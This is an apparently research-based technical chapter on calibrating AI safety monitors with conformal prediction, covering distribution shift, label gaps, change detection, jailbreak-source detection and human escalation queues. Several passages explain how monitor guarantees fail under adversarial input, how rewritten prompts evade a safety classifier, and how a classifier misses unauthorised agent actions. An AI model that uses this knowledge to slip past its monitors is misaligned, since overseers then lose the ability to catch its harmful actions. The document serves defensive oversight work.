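Engineers usually have to estimate the ratios. They can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs, and use p̂/(1 − p̂) as the weight, where p̂ is the estimated probability that an input comes from deployment. In the wing experiment, two such classifiers each gave 91.0% coverage. One sometimes estimated p̂ as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers kept its estimates between 0.01 and 0.99.

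Agent transcripts have far more than five features, so the ratios are harder to estimate. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) computes them from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning, and reports better coverage than the ordinary method when subjects in the MMLU benchmark change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead uses a classifier that estimates which known group a case belongs to, and its guarantee depends on how well calibrated that classifier is. In the paper's hallucination detection test, the ordinary method also came close to the target recall on average, but its recall varied more across mixes of groups.

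A few large weights do not always reduce the calibration set's effective size by much. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group of inputs becomes 21 times as common and the other weights are about 0.99. Bounds that depend only on the largest weight treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, but by the formula for n̂, its effective size falls by only about a sixth.

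Reweighting inputs has no effect when only the meaning of "unsafe" changes, because each input is as likely in deployment as in calibration and so every weight is 1. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, a mild change of this kind required fresh labels. Recalibrating on them brought the accuracy of accepted answers back to 91.3% but roughly halved the acceptance rate. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated system abstained on every case.

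### When only reviewed cases have labels

Many organisations get their labels from reviewers who look only at what the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 unsafe actions and reviewers label those 900, so the 100 misses never enter the calibration set. If engineers then choose a cut-off that keeps 90% of the labelled unsafe actions, the monitor will flag only 810 of the next 1,000, although the missed-detection rate measured on the labelled actions is still 10%. If they recalibrate in the same way on those 810, the monitor will flag only 729 of the next 1,000. The true missed-detection rate will have risen from 10% to 27% without any change in the agent or its users.

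Barber and colleagues describe a similar problem in election forecasting. Counties report their votes at different times, partly because of time zones, so the early counties are not a random sample of all counties. To simulate this, they trained on the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted results for the other 1,957.

The overseer can avoid the problem by also sending a random share of unflagged actions to reviewers. Each labelled case is then weighted by one divided by its chance of review, which the overseer knows. Suppose reviewers label every flagged action and 1% of the others. Of the 1,000 unsafe actions, they would label the 900 flagged ones, each with weight 1, and on average one of the 100 unflagged ones, with weight 100. The effective sample size is 1,000²/(900 + 10,000), or about 92 cases. If they label 10% of the unflagged actions, the effective size rises to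 about 526. Without random review, the overlap condition fails.

### Giving more weight to recent cases

When nobody can estimate likelihood ratios, engineers can still trust some calibration cases more than others. Barber and colleagues assign each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and give the new case a weight of 1. For any joint distribution of the data, coverage is then at least

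1 − α − (Σ wᵢ dᵢ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the full sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero, so the weights cost no coverage.

For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. With equal weights, the bound therefore allows a loss of up to 2d, which makes it weaker than the α + d bound for a single change between calibration and deployment. But the weaker bound also applies to gradual drift and dependent cases. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that real traffic comes in long conversations and sudden spikes, so its cases depend on each other.

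Suppose each case has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one. If the cases are independent and the distribution changed abruptly k labelled cases ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99^k, which is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. Faster decay would lower this bound sooner, but it would also shrink the effective calibration set. Even at 0.99, the labelled cases together have less than 99 times the weight of the case being predicted, so that case always has more than 1% of the total weight. A target error rate of 1% or lower therefore gives an infinite threshold, however many labelled cases there are.

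Barber and colleagues tested these weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, both had about 90% coverage. The weighted version needs a steady supply of new labels, whereas weights based on likelihood ratios can use unlabelled deployment data.

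### Sets that allow for the worst case

Cauchois and colleagues make the sets large enough for every shift up to a stated size. One of their measures of size is based on how much the likelihood ratio between deployment and calibration varies. Let V be its variance over the calibration distribution. If a threshold has coverage β before the shift, its coverage afterwards is at least

β − √(V β(1 − β)),

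or zero if this is negative. The engineers choose the largest V they want to allow for, and raise β until this worst case equals 1 − α.

With V = 0.04, for example, half of the cases could become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common, or 1% of the cases could become about three times as common. If those 1% are the cases the monitor gets wrong, its error rate rises from 1% to about 3%. To keep the worst case at 1%, the monitor has to be calibrated to an error rate of about 0.17%, which takes roughly 580 unsafe calibration cases instead of 99. To keep the worst case at 10%, it has to be calibrated to an error rate of about 5.5%.

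V is hard to choose. Cauchois and colleagues suggest looking for large subgroups of the calibration data with unusually high scores, and allowing for enough shift to protect them. They describe this method as well motivated but heuristic. The method assumes that future changes will resemble differences already present in the data. If the real shift is somewhat larger than the allowance, coverage falls gradually below the target.

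Allowing for more kinds of shift makes the sets less informative. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the engineers allow for every possible reweighting of the inputs, the sets must have the promised coverage for each individual input. Without further assumptions, such sets are almost as uninformative as those of the monitor that ignores its input.

### Changed context and misleading inputs

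Coverage can fall even when the cases stay the same, because context can change a model's scores. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that coverage calibrated at 90% fell to about 74% when the context around unchanged questions altered the models' scores. Reweighting the questions can't correct for this change. An overseer who relies on the guarantee therefore also needs the context in which a monitor reads a case to match the context used in calibration.

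If someone chooses inputs to mislead the monitor, a fixed calibration set gives no bound on the error rate. Calibration limits how often errors occur among cases like those in the calibration set, but a person can search for the errors that remain, and the error rate among the chosen cases can be 100%. The distance d may then be close to 1, which makes the bound α + d uninformative. There is also no fixed deployment distribution from which to compute likelihood ratios, because the person can change the inputs after engineers estimate the ratios. Picking the highest-rewarded of many answers can concentrate errors in a similar way without any hostile intent.

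Worst-case sets don't solve this problem either. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of unsafe actions, and all the unsafe actions in deployment come from that 1%. The likelihood ratio is then 100 for those actions and 0 for the others, so V is 99. To allow for a shift of this size and keep a 1% target, the monitor would need an error rate of about one in a million, which requires about a million unsafe calibration cases. Even then, the person could look for inputs that the monitor still misses.

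## Can a running system detect or correct a broken guarantee?

The methods described so far fix a threshold before deployment. If some true labels become known afterwards, a running system can use them to adjust its threshold after each error, or to test whether new cases still resemble the calibration set.

### Adjusting the error rate after each case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate α_t that changes after every case. The set for case t contains each label whose conformal p-value is above α_t. If err_t is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the update is

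α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is still the target and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises it slightly. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points and a correct set raises it by 0.05 points, so one miss cancels 19 correct sets.

Adding up the updates over T cases and rearranging gives

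misses/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The working rate can't drift far. Below zero, every set contains all the labels, so there are no misses and the rate rises. Above one, every set is empty, so every case is a miss and the rate falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Hence

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

For α_1 = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.96/(0.01T), or 96/T, so it takes about 9,600 labelled cases to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target.

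Nearly all of this allowance is for too few misses. Because α_{T+1} is at least −0.01, the number of misses can exceed 5% of the cases by at most (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 6. After 600 labelled cases, an overseer therefore knows that the error rate so far is at most 6%.

The derivation assumes nothing about the cases, so the bound holds even if they drift, depend on each other or come from an attacker. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target, and highlighted four stocks for which a fixed error rate clearly failed. With the adaptive rate, coverage over 500-trading-day windows varied no more than it would if each forecast had an independent 10% chance of missing.

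### Why the average promises nothing about the next case

A monitor that ignores its input can also meet this bound, for example by repeatedly returning {safe, unsafe} 19 times and then the empty set once. A large step size makes the adaptive method behave more like this. With γ = 0.2, the bound guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target after only 575 cases. But a single miss lowers the working rate from 5% to −14%, so at least the next 14 sets contain both labels.

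Misses can also cluster. With γ = 0.01, a run of 900 correct sets raises the working rate from 5% to 50%. If the agent then changes abruptly, the monitor could miss 53 cases in a row before its working rate drops below zero. The error rate over all 953 cases would still be only 5.6%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst gap between the target and the actual error rate in any window of 100 or 250 cases.

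Engineers can prevent this drift by capping the working rate at the target. In the example, the cap reduces the longest possible run of misses from 53 to six. The limit of six excess misses still holds, because the cap can only lower the working rate. However, the cap also makes the sets larger in periods when the monitor does well.

To limit missed detections, the overseer must also run the update on unsafe actions alone. Otherwise, when harm is rare, a monitor that always answers {safe} would count as too cautious. The 600 labelled cases must therefore all be unsafe actions, and finding that many takes about 60,000 actions if 1% are unsafe.

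### Adjusting how cautiously a system acts

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea directly to decisions. A setting λ works as a dial for caution, with higher values allowing bolder actions. After each action the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and turns the dial:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size.

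The bound requires a safe fallback. There must be a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if the dial stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. If the dial doesn't start far below λ_safe, the average loss after t steps (for t of at least K) is then at most

ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

Adaptive conformal inference is the special case where the fallback is the set of all labels. This fallback works immediately, so K = 1 and λ_safe = 0, and the formula gives the 6/t derived above.

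When a system takes actions, engineers have to find a fallback, and doing nothing may not be safe. In the paper's simulated test, a robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from recordings. A rival method, which used adaptive prediction sets for the pedestrians' paths, sometimes made the robot stop, and pedestrians then ran into it. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database could also cause damage.

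The dial adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, with a target average distance of two metres from the nearest person. With the three larger step sizes, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest step size, it kept an average distance of 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. This was a single scene, but it shows that a system can meet its average target and still cause the accident the target was meant to prevent.

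Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used Conformal Decision Theory to hold AI agents' violation rates close to chosen targets.

### When labels arrive late

These updates need the true outcome of every case. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a mail-sorting centre that uses a model to read zip codes. If a person supplies the correct code for every letter, the centre doesn't need the model, so in practice labels arrive late or for only some cases.

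El Halabi and Brandt analyse a version for labels that arrive τ cases late. Each update starts from the working rate used τ cases earlier, so the method in effect runs τ separate working rates in turn, each learning from only one in every τ cases. The bound grows in proportion to τ, so with τ = 1,000 it rises from 96/T to 96,000/T and takes 9.6 million cases to fall to one percentage point.

Updating a single working rate whenever a label arrives does much better. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) shows that the delay then adds only (d + 1)/T to the bound, where d is the longest delay and T is the number of cases. With the same step size and delay, the bound is about 1,100/T, so 110,000 cases are enough to bring it down to 0.01. After an abrupt change, though, the monitor may still handle about 1,000 cases at the old setting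 before the first label from the new period arrives.

An overseer may also be unable to track every case that awaits a label. Wang and Simeone's method tracks a random selection and gives each label it receives more weight to make up for those it loses. The number of cases it must be able to track at once grows only with the logarithm of T/d, where T is the number of cases and d is the delay before a label arrives. For a million cases and a delay of 1,000, this logarithm is about 7, whereas tracking every pending case would mean tracking about 1,000 at once. The comparison ignores constant factors.

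### When missed harms leave no trace

More seriously, labels may be missing exactly where the monitor fails. If reviewers see only flagged actions, the update never records a missed unsafe action, and each unsafe action they find raises the working rate by 0.05 percentage points. After 900 such actions, the working rate is 50%, and the monitor misses about half of all unsafe actions even if nothing else has changed.

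Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a milder form of this problem, in which the system sees the true label only if the set contains it. In their example, a user can point out the right document only if the search results include it. The system can therefore infer from a missing label that its set missed. A monitor that answers {safe} cannot make this inference when nobody checks, because the label is missing whether or not the answer was correct.

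Random checks of unflagged actions help here too. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides each update by the probability p_t that the case gets a label:

α_{t+1} = α_t + (γ/p_t)(α − err_t) if the case gets a label, and α_{t+1} = α_t otherwise.

On average, this equals the update that would be made if every label were available, but individual steps can be very large. If reviewers check 1% of unflagged actions, each miss they find counts as 100 and lowers the working rate by 95 percentage points at γ = 0.01. Reducing γ to 0.0001 shrinks the drop to 0.95 points but raises the limit on expected excess misses from 6 to about 600.

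Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that nobody ever checks a set the monitor has returned. For each case, their method, OCPQ, either returns a set or asks for the label. It asks at random, with a small fixed probability. A label reveals how every candidate threshold would have done on that case, so the method can estimate a score for each threshold, including those it has never used. It then tends to choose thresholds whose sets are often correct and no looser than necessary. With m candidate thresholds, the expected coverage over T cases is at least

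β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^{1/3},

where β is a number that the engineers choose. The method asks for labels on an expected share T^{−1/3} of the cases and counts each of these as a miss. With 32 thresholds and a million cases, it needs about 10,000 labels, and coverage is at most 4.7 percentage points below β.

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on a classifier that sorts prompts into "safe" and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. With 64 thresholds and β = 0.75, the sets for the rewritten prompts had 72% coverage and contained three labels on average, although the method used only about 5% of the true labels. The formula guarantees only 48% coverage for this number of prompts. The guarantee assumes that an attacker fixes all the prompts in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes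 tactics after seeing how the monitor responds.

### When a single failure is too many

None of this work on missing labels helps if a single failure does irreversible damage. A target miss rate of 1% over 10,000 unsafe actions allows 100 misses, and one of the missed actions could delete the only copy of a database.

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, considers a stricter rule, under which the number of misses may never exceed αt after any case t. With a 1% limit, the first 99 sets must contain every possible label, and so must any later set for which a miss would break the limit. This rule makes sets larger even when the distribution of scores is known exactly, because chance misses would otherwise break the limit. The increase can be modest. Under certain regularity conditions, the expected total increase over the first T cases need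 only grow like T^{1/3}, which is 100 for a million cases, up to a constant factor.

But the rule needs the true label after every case, and the first miss it allows may be irreversible. If no miss is acceptable, α is zero and every set must contain every label. Irreversible actions therefore need a safeguard, such as human approval or a backup, that does not depend on an adjustable error rate.

### Detecting a change by betting

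Correction can also hide the problem that made it necessary. If a monitor's scores become worthless, adaptive conformal inference can still reach 95% coverage by returning both labels almost every time. An overseer who looks only at coverage would not notice the failure, so a separate test for changes is useful.

Conformal test martingales provide one. For each new labelled case, the system computes a conformal p-value by ranking the true label's score among the earlier ones, breaking ties at random. As long as the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Now imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values will be small. One simple bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by

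1.5 − p

after each p-value p. If the p-values are uniform, this factor averages 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the betting continues. An alarm at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

Suppose the monitor's scores then get worse, and the p-values lie between 0 and 0.5. The wealth now grows by about 24% per case, so it takes about 21 cases to go from 1 unit to 100.

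During a long quiet period the bettor may lose money, which delays a later alarm. The system can avoid this by starting a new bet at every case. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives two ways of sizing these bets. If the stakes add up to at most one unit, the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds. If each new bet can be a full unit, the weaker guarantee is only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases.

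An ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system begins reweighting the calibration cases to match the new inputs. The main martingale uses the reweighted p-values, so it raises an alarm only if reweighting doesn't account for the change. If both have detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data. If only the main one has, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

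The researchers tested WATCH on data about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors by changing the relation between inputs and labels. WATCH took 116, 190 and 173 cases on average to detect the change. A method that tested directly whether the miss rate had risen took 537, 603 and 803 cases with the same 1% limit on false alarms. All these cases had labels, so if reviewers label only one case in 20, detection that needs 116 labels would take about 2,300 cases.

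The false-alarm guarantee also has conditions. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem because reweighted p-values are independent only if a new case doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones. The shift that WATCH tests for meets this condition. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which uses a similar betting test, shows that late labels do no harm if the delay is unrelated to the outcomes. If users report failures sooner than successes, the early labels contain too many failures and could set off a false alarm.

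### Detecting a new kind of attack

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persist-3, which is designed to test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a known source, meaning a known attack method used on a particular model. It needs no labels during deployment, and it should not raise an alarm when the stream switches from one known source to another.

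For each prompt, the detector reads the model's internal activations before the model replies and measures their distance from the typical activations for each known source k. It then ranks this distance among the distances for the calibration prompts from that source, which gives a conformal p-value, p_k.

The detector then combines the p-values in three steps.

1. For each source, average −ln p_k over the last ten prompts. If the prompts come from that source, this average is about 1, and it is larger if they fit the source badly.
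2. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
3. Raise an alarm if this smallest average is at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose there are three known sources and the threshold is 2 (invented numbers). Prompts from one of these sources might give averages of 1.0, 3.5 and 4.2. The smallest is below 2, so there is no alarm, though a test that reacted whenever any source fitted badly would raise one. Prompts from a new source might give averages of 2.6, 3.1 and 4.0. The smallest is now above 2, which raises an alarm if it lasts for three prompts.

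The persistence rule removes isolated peaks. Each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts, so an earlier source stops affecting it soon after a switch. Engineers set the threshold using only known sources. They choose it so that alarms go off in at most 1% of validation streams from a single source and at most 5% of those that switch between known sources.

Qian and colleagues used 11 attack methods and four language models, and treated one method at a time as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen sources. A cumulative test, which collects evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. The cumulative test does better because weak evidence can build up over hundreds of prompts, but evidence from before a switch can still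 affect it. Attacks that resembled a known method were the hardest for Persist-3 to detect.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 to see what the alarms would add to two existing guardrails, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, every later prompt in the stream went to stricter review.

| System | Successful attacks intercepted | Extra prompts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | none |
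| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| MTK with cumulative test | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | none |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with cumulative test | 40.0% | 16.1% |

Because of the alarms, the share of originally successful attacks that were escalated to stricter review rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. About half or more of these attacks still got through. The figures assume that stricter review stops every harmful reply.

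All the streams consisted of attack prompts, which makes the task easier than monitoring ordinary traffic. A harmless question doesn't fit any known attack method either, so a stream of ordinary prompts could set off the alarm. Engineers would first have to separate the suspicious prompts, for example with a guardrail, but a new attack that evades the guardrail would never reach the detector.

### What an alarm should trigger

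An alarm means that the old calibration may no longer apply, so the overseer should stop relying on {safe} verdicts until engineers find the cause. Until then, the system can use its fallback, such as sending every action to a stronger check or pausing the agent where that is safe. Qian and colleagues keep the stricter review in place even if later prompts look familiar again, because an attacker could otherwise end it by returning to a known method for 12 prompts.

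The right repair depends on what changed. Reweighting may be enough when familiar inputs appear in a new mix, but a new policy or tool requires new labels. A new attack method needs its own calibration prompts, and Persist-3 can then treat it as a known source.

The new calibration cases must date from after the change, and the same minimum numbers apply. Adaptive conformal inference can adjust the threshold while reviewers label these cases, if they also check some unflagged actions. The overseer should then watch the working rate as well as the coverage, because a fall from 5% towards zero means the monitor is maintaining its coverage only by returning more ambiguous sets.

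## Which cases should go to a human, and at what cost?

The simplest escalation rule is to act when the prediction set contains one option and pass every other case to a human. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system that applies this rule to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each letter a probability p of being the right choice. Each option gets the usual score, 1 − p, and the set contains the options whose scores are no higher than a calibrated threshold. If the set contains one step, the robot carries it out. If it contains a step for each bowl, the robot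 asks which one the person meant.

The person picks the right step if it is in the set and otherwise stops the robot. The robot therefore fails only when the set misses the right step, so coverage of 1 − ε gives a task completion rate of at least 1 − ε. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, with a threshold strict enough to give 99% confidence in this rate. For tasks with several steps, they scored each scenario by its worst step, so one threshold covered the whole task.

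In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo had a target success rate of 85%. It chose a correct plan in 87% of the tasks and asked for help in 67%. A rival method, which added steps to the set until their raw probabilities reached a chosen total, had the same success rate but needed help in 81% of the tasks. Without help, the robot was right 62% of the time. GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, also reached the target, but asked for help in 86% of cases.

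Those language models are long outdated, but other systems now use the same rule. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same calibration to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions, and the debating judges described earlier send a case to a human when their set is ambiguous.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If a fraction e of the answers are wrong, the completion rate can fall by up to e times the fraction of tasks in which the robot asks a question. If 5% of answers are wrong and the robot asks in 67% of tasks, the guaranteed completion rate falls from 85% to about 82%.

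### Deriving escalation from costs

The size of a prediction set doesn't measure how much damage an error would do or whether a person would decide better. Learning to defer, a family of methods that *AI, Meet Human* (2024) surveys, instead compares the loss from the model's errors if it decides a case with the loss from the human's errors if it defers.

Chow's rule can be adapted to do the same for a monitor. As before, allowing an action costs um on average and blocking it costs (1 − u)f, where u is the probability that it is unsafe, m the loss from a miss and f the loss from a false alarm. If a review costs r, and reviewers miss a share e of unsafe actions but never block a safe one, the expected cost of review is

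r + uem.

Review is cheaper than allowing the action when u > r / (m(1 − e)).

Here are two invented actions, with a review price of $2, a loss of $50 for each wrong block, and reviewers who miss a fifth of unsafe actions:

| Action | Probability unsafe | Loss if unsafe | Allow | Block | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a temporary file | 0.40 | $5 | $2.00 | $30.00 | $2.40 |
| Changes a production database | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 | $50 | $22 |

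With the threshold of 0.64 from the running example, the first action gets {safe, unsafe} and the second gets {safe}. The simple rule would send the first to a reviewer and let the second through, but reviewing only the second is cheapest.

The second result depends on a probability of one in 10,000, and few monitors estimate such small probabilities accurately. If the true probability were one in a million, allowing the change would cost only $1 on average. An overseer can avoid relying on such estimates by listing actions that always need approval, regardless of the monitor's output. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

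### When review pays for itself

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal tested the simple rule on 15 imbalanced datasets, covering subjects such as card fraud, hospital readmissions and truck failures. They used seven kinds of classifier and a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated a single threshold for both labels, coverage of the rare class averaged 30.5% and was lowest, at 0.8%, for failures of a truck's air-pressure system. Class-conditional calibration raised the average to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases sent to a human from 12.5% to 38.3%.

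Whether those reviews are worth their price depends on what they save. Let π be the share of cases in the rare class. Let F₀ and M₀ be the false alarm and missed-detection rates of a classifier that decides every case, with its cut-off chosen to minimise cost. Let F₁ and M₁ be the rates of the same errors among the singletons of the system with review, still as shares of all common and all rare cases. If the system defers a share d of the cases, the break-even price of a review is

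r* = [(1 − π) f (F₀ − F₁) + π m (M₀ − M₁)] / d.

The numerator is the average saving per case from avoided errors, and d is the number of reviews per case needed to achieve it. The formula assumes that reviewers are always right.

In the experiments, a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost 10. Averaged over the datasets, errors cost 0.340 per case with no review and 0.143 when class-conditional sets were used to choose cases for review. These figures appear to exclude the cost of the reviews themselves. If so, review lowers the total cost only when each review costs less than (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, where 0.383 is the share of cases reviewed. This comes to about 0.51, or roughly half the cost of a false alarm.

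A more cautious version deferred 71.9% of the cases and cut the cost of errors to 0.021. Its break-even price is 0.44, but the reviews it adds to the first version break even at only 0.36. At a price of 0.40, both versions would be cheaper than no review, and the first would be the cheaper of the two. An overseer therefore has to ask what the next batch of reviews would save, because reviews can save money on average even when the last batch loses money.

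The paper's own break-even prices are higher, ranging from 0.82 when a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm to 4.35 when it costs 50 times as much. The paper also gives the cost without review as 0.510 in its text but 0.340 in its table. The formula is safer to use than any of these numbers. Singh and colleagues also report that review saved money only when reviewers got fewer than 18% of their cases wrong.

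### A day's review queue

Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% are unsafe. Their monitor flags 90% of the unsafe actions and 1% of the safe ones, and every flagged action goes to a reviewer. These numbers are invented.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 500 | 545 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 49,450 | 49,455 |
| All actions | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

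Reviewers get 545 cases a day, of which 45 (8%) are unsafe. If they miss a fifth of those 45, nine more unsafe actions go ahead, raising the daily total of misses from 5 to 14. The system then stops only 72% of unsafe actions, although the monitor detects 90%. With these reviewers, even a perfect monitor could not bring the overall missed-detection rate below 20%.

Suppose the monitor also escalates its ambiguous sets, which make up another 3% of the actions and add 1,500 reviews. If these cases include three of the five unsafe actions that the monitor had let through, reviewers catch 2.4 of the three on average, and the daily misses fall from 14 to 11.6. Stopping one unsafe action takes about 15 reviews in the flagged group and 625 in the ambiguous group. At $2 a review, each unsafe action stopped in the ambiguous group costs $1,250, which is cheap if the action would have wiped a database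 but expensive if it would have cluttered a folder.

### When reviewers can't see everything

If the reviewers can handle only 1,000 cases a day, they might take the 545 flagged actions first and then a random 455 of the ambiguous ones. The table gives the result for several capacities, assuming that actions nobody has time to review go ahead.

| Reviews per day | Unsafe actions that reach a reviewer | Missed before review | Missed in total |
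|---|---|---|---|
| 2,045 | 48.0 of 50 | 4% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 45.9 of 50 | 8% | 27% |
| 545 | 45.0 of 50 | 10% | 28% |
| 300 | 24.8 of 50 | 50% | 60% |

With only 1,000 reviews a day, a monitor calibrated for a 4% missed-detection rate has an actual rate of 8%. The company could keep the rate at 4% by blocking the cases reviewers don't reach, but this would block about 1,040 safe actions a day.

Singh and colleagues suggest raising the tolerated error rate until the review queue fits the reviewers' capacity. The guarantee then holds only at the new rate. If the two labels have separate thresholds and every set that contains "unsafe" goes to review, only a higher tolerance for missed unsafe actions will shorten the queue.

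Capacity also has to exceed the average load by a margin, because cases arrive unevenly. For one reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The wait is one review time at 50%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) points out that platforms often use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to review, although the numbers of posts and available reviewers change over time. A fixed review price r doesn't adjust to these changes either. When the queue is long, each new case delays the ones behind it, so r should rise with the length of the queue.

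The random checks of unflagged actions recommended earlier also take up capacity. In the example, five of the 49,455 unflagged actions are unsafe, so a hundred random checks a day would include an unsafe one about every 99 days.

### A stronger check, a specialist or a human

Cases can be escalated to another automated check instead of a person. In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the second check is the same model with time to reason. Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of unauthorised ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. At these rates, the first stage would flag about 4,290 actions a day in the queue of 50,000. Adding the second stage would reduce that to about 240 but let through about five more unsafe actions.

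The misses rise because the second stage receives only the cases that the first has flagged. It can clear those cases, but even a much stronger model in its place couldn't catch a case that the first stage allowed. To reduce misses, the first stage must also send on cases it would otherwise allow with low confidence, as the cascade of AI judges does.

A block in Claude Code usually goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm then leads to one retry. A human has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

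People are the most expensive reviewers and not always the most accurate. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped six of the 116 it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Asking these testers to review everything the classifier allowed would have added little safety.

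The testers were doing paid coding work in an artificial environment, so trained reviewers with time to read each case could do much better. Claude Code's users also seem to examine larger decisions more carefully, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. People may therefore give better answers when they are asked fewer, more substantial questions.

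When several experts are available, the prediction set can help decide which one to ask. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, send each case to the expert who is best at telling apart the labels still in the set. They measure this by the expert's accuracy on past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer were among those labels. For example, if a monitor's set is {deletes data, leaks data}, the case goes to the expert who confuses those two least, even if that expert is poor at spotting fraud.

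Bary and colleagues tested their method on skin-lesion images with seven possible diagnoses and nine simulated experts. The image classifiers alone were right 81% to 84% of the time, and the best expert 81%. Classifiers and experts together were right 90% to 91% of the time, with an expert deciding 32% to 39% of the cases. The strongest alternative, a model trained to choose when to defer and to whom, was about as accurate and deferred only 7% to 15% of the cases. But its classifier had extra training, and it needed 8,000 labels from each expert instead of 840. It would also need retraining whenever an expert joined or left, whereas Bary and colleagues' method needs only a small set of the new expert's past answers.

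The method doesn't help when a monitor's only labels are "safe" and "unsafe". Every ambiguous set then contains both labels, so the measure is just each expert's overall accuracy, and the same person gets every ambiguous case. The set can be used to choose a specialist only if the labels distinguish kinds of harm. The method also doesn't account for the length of that specialist's queue.

### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

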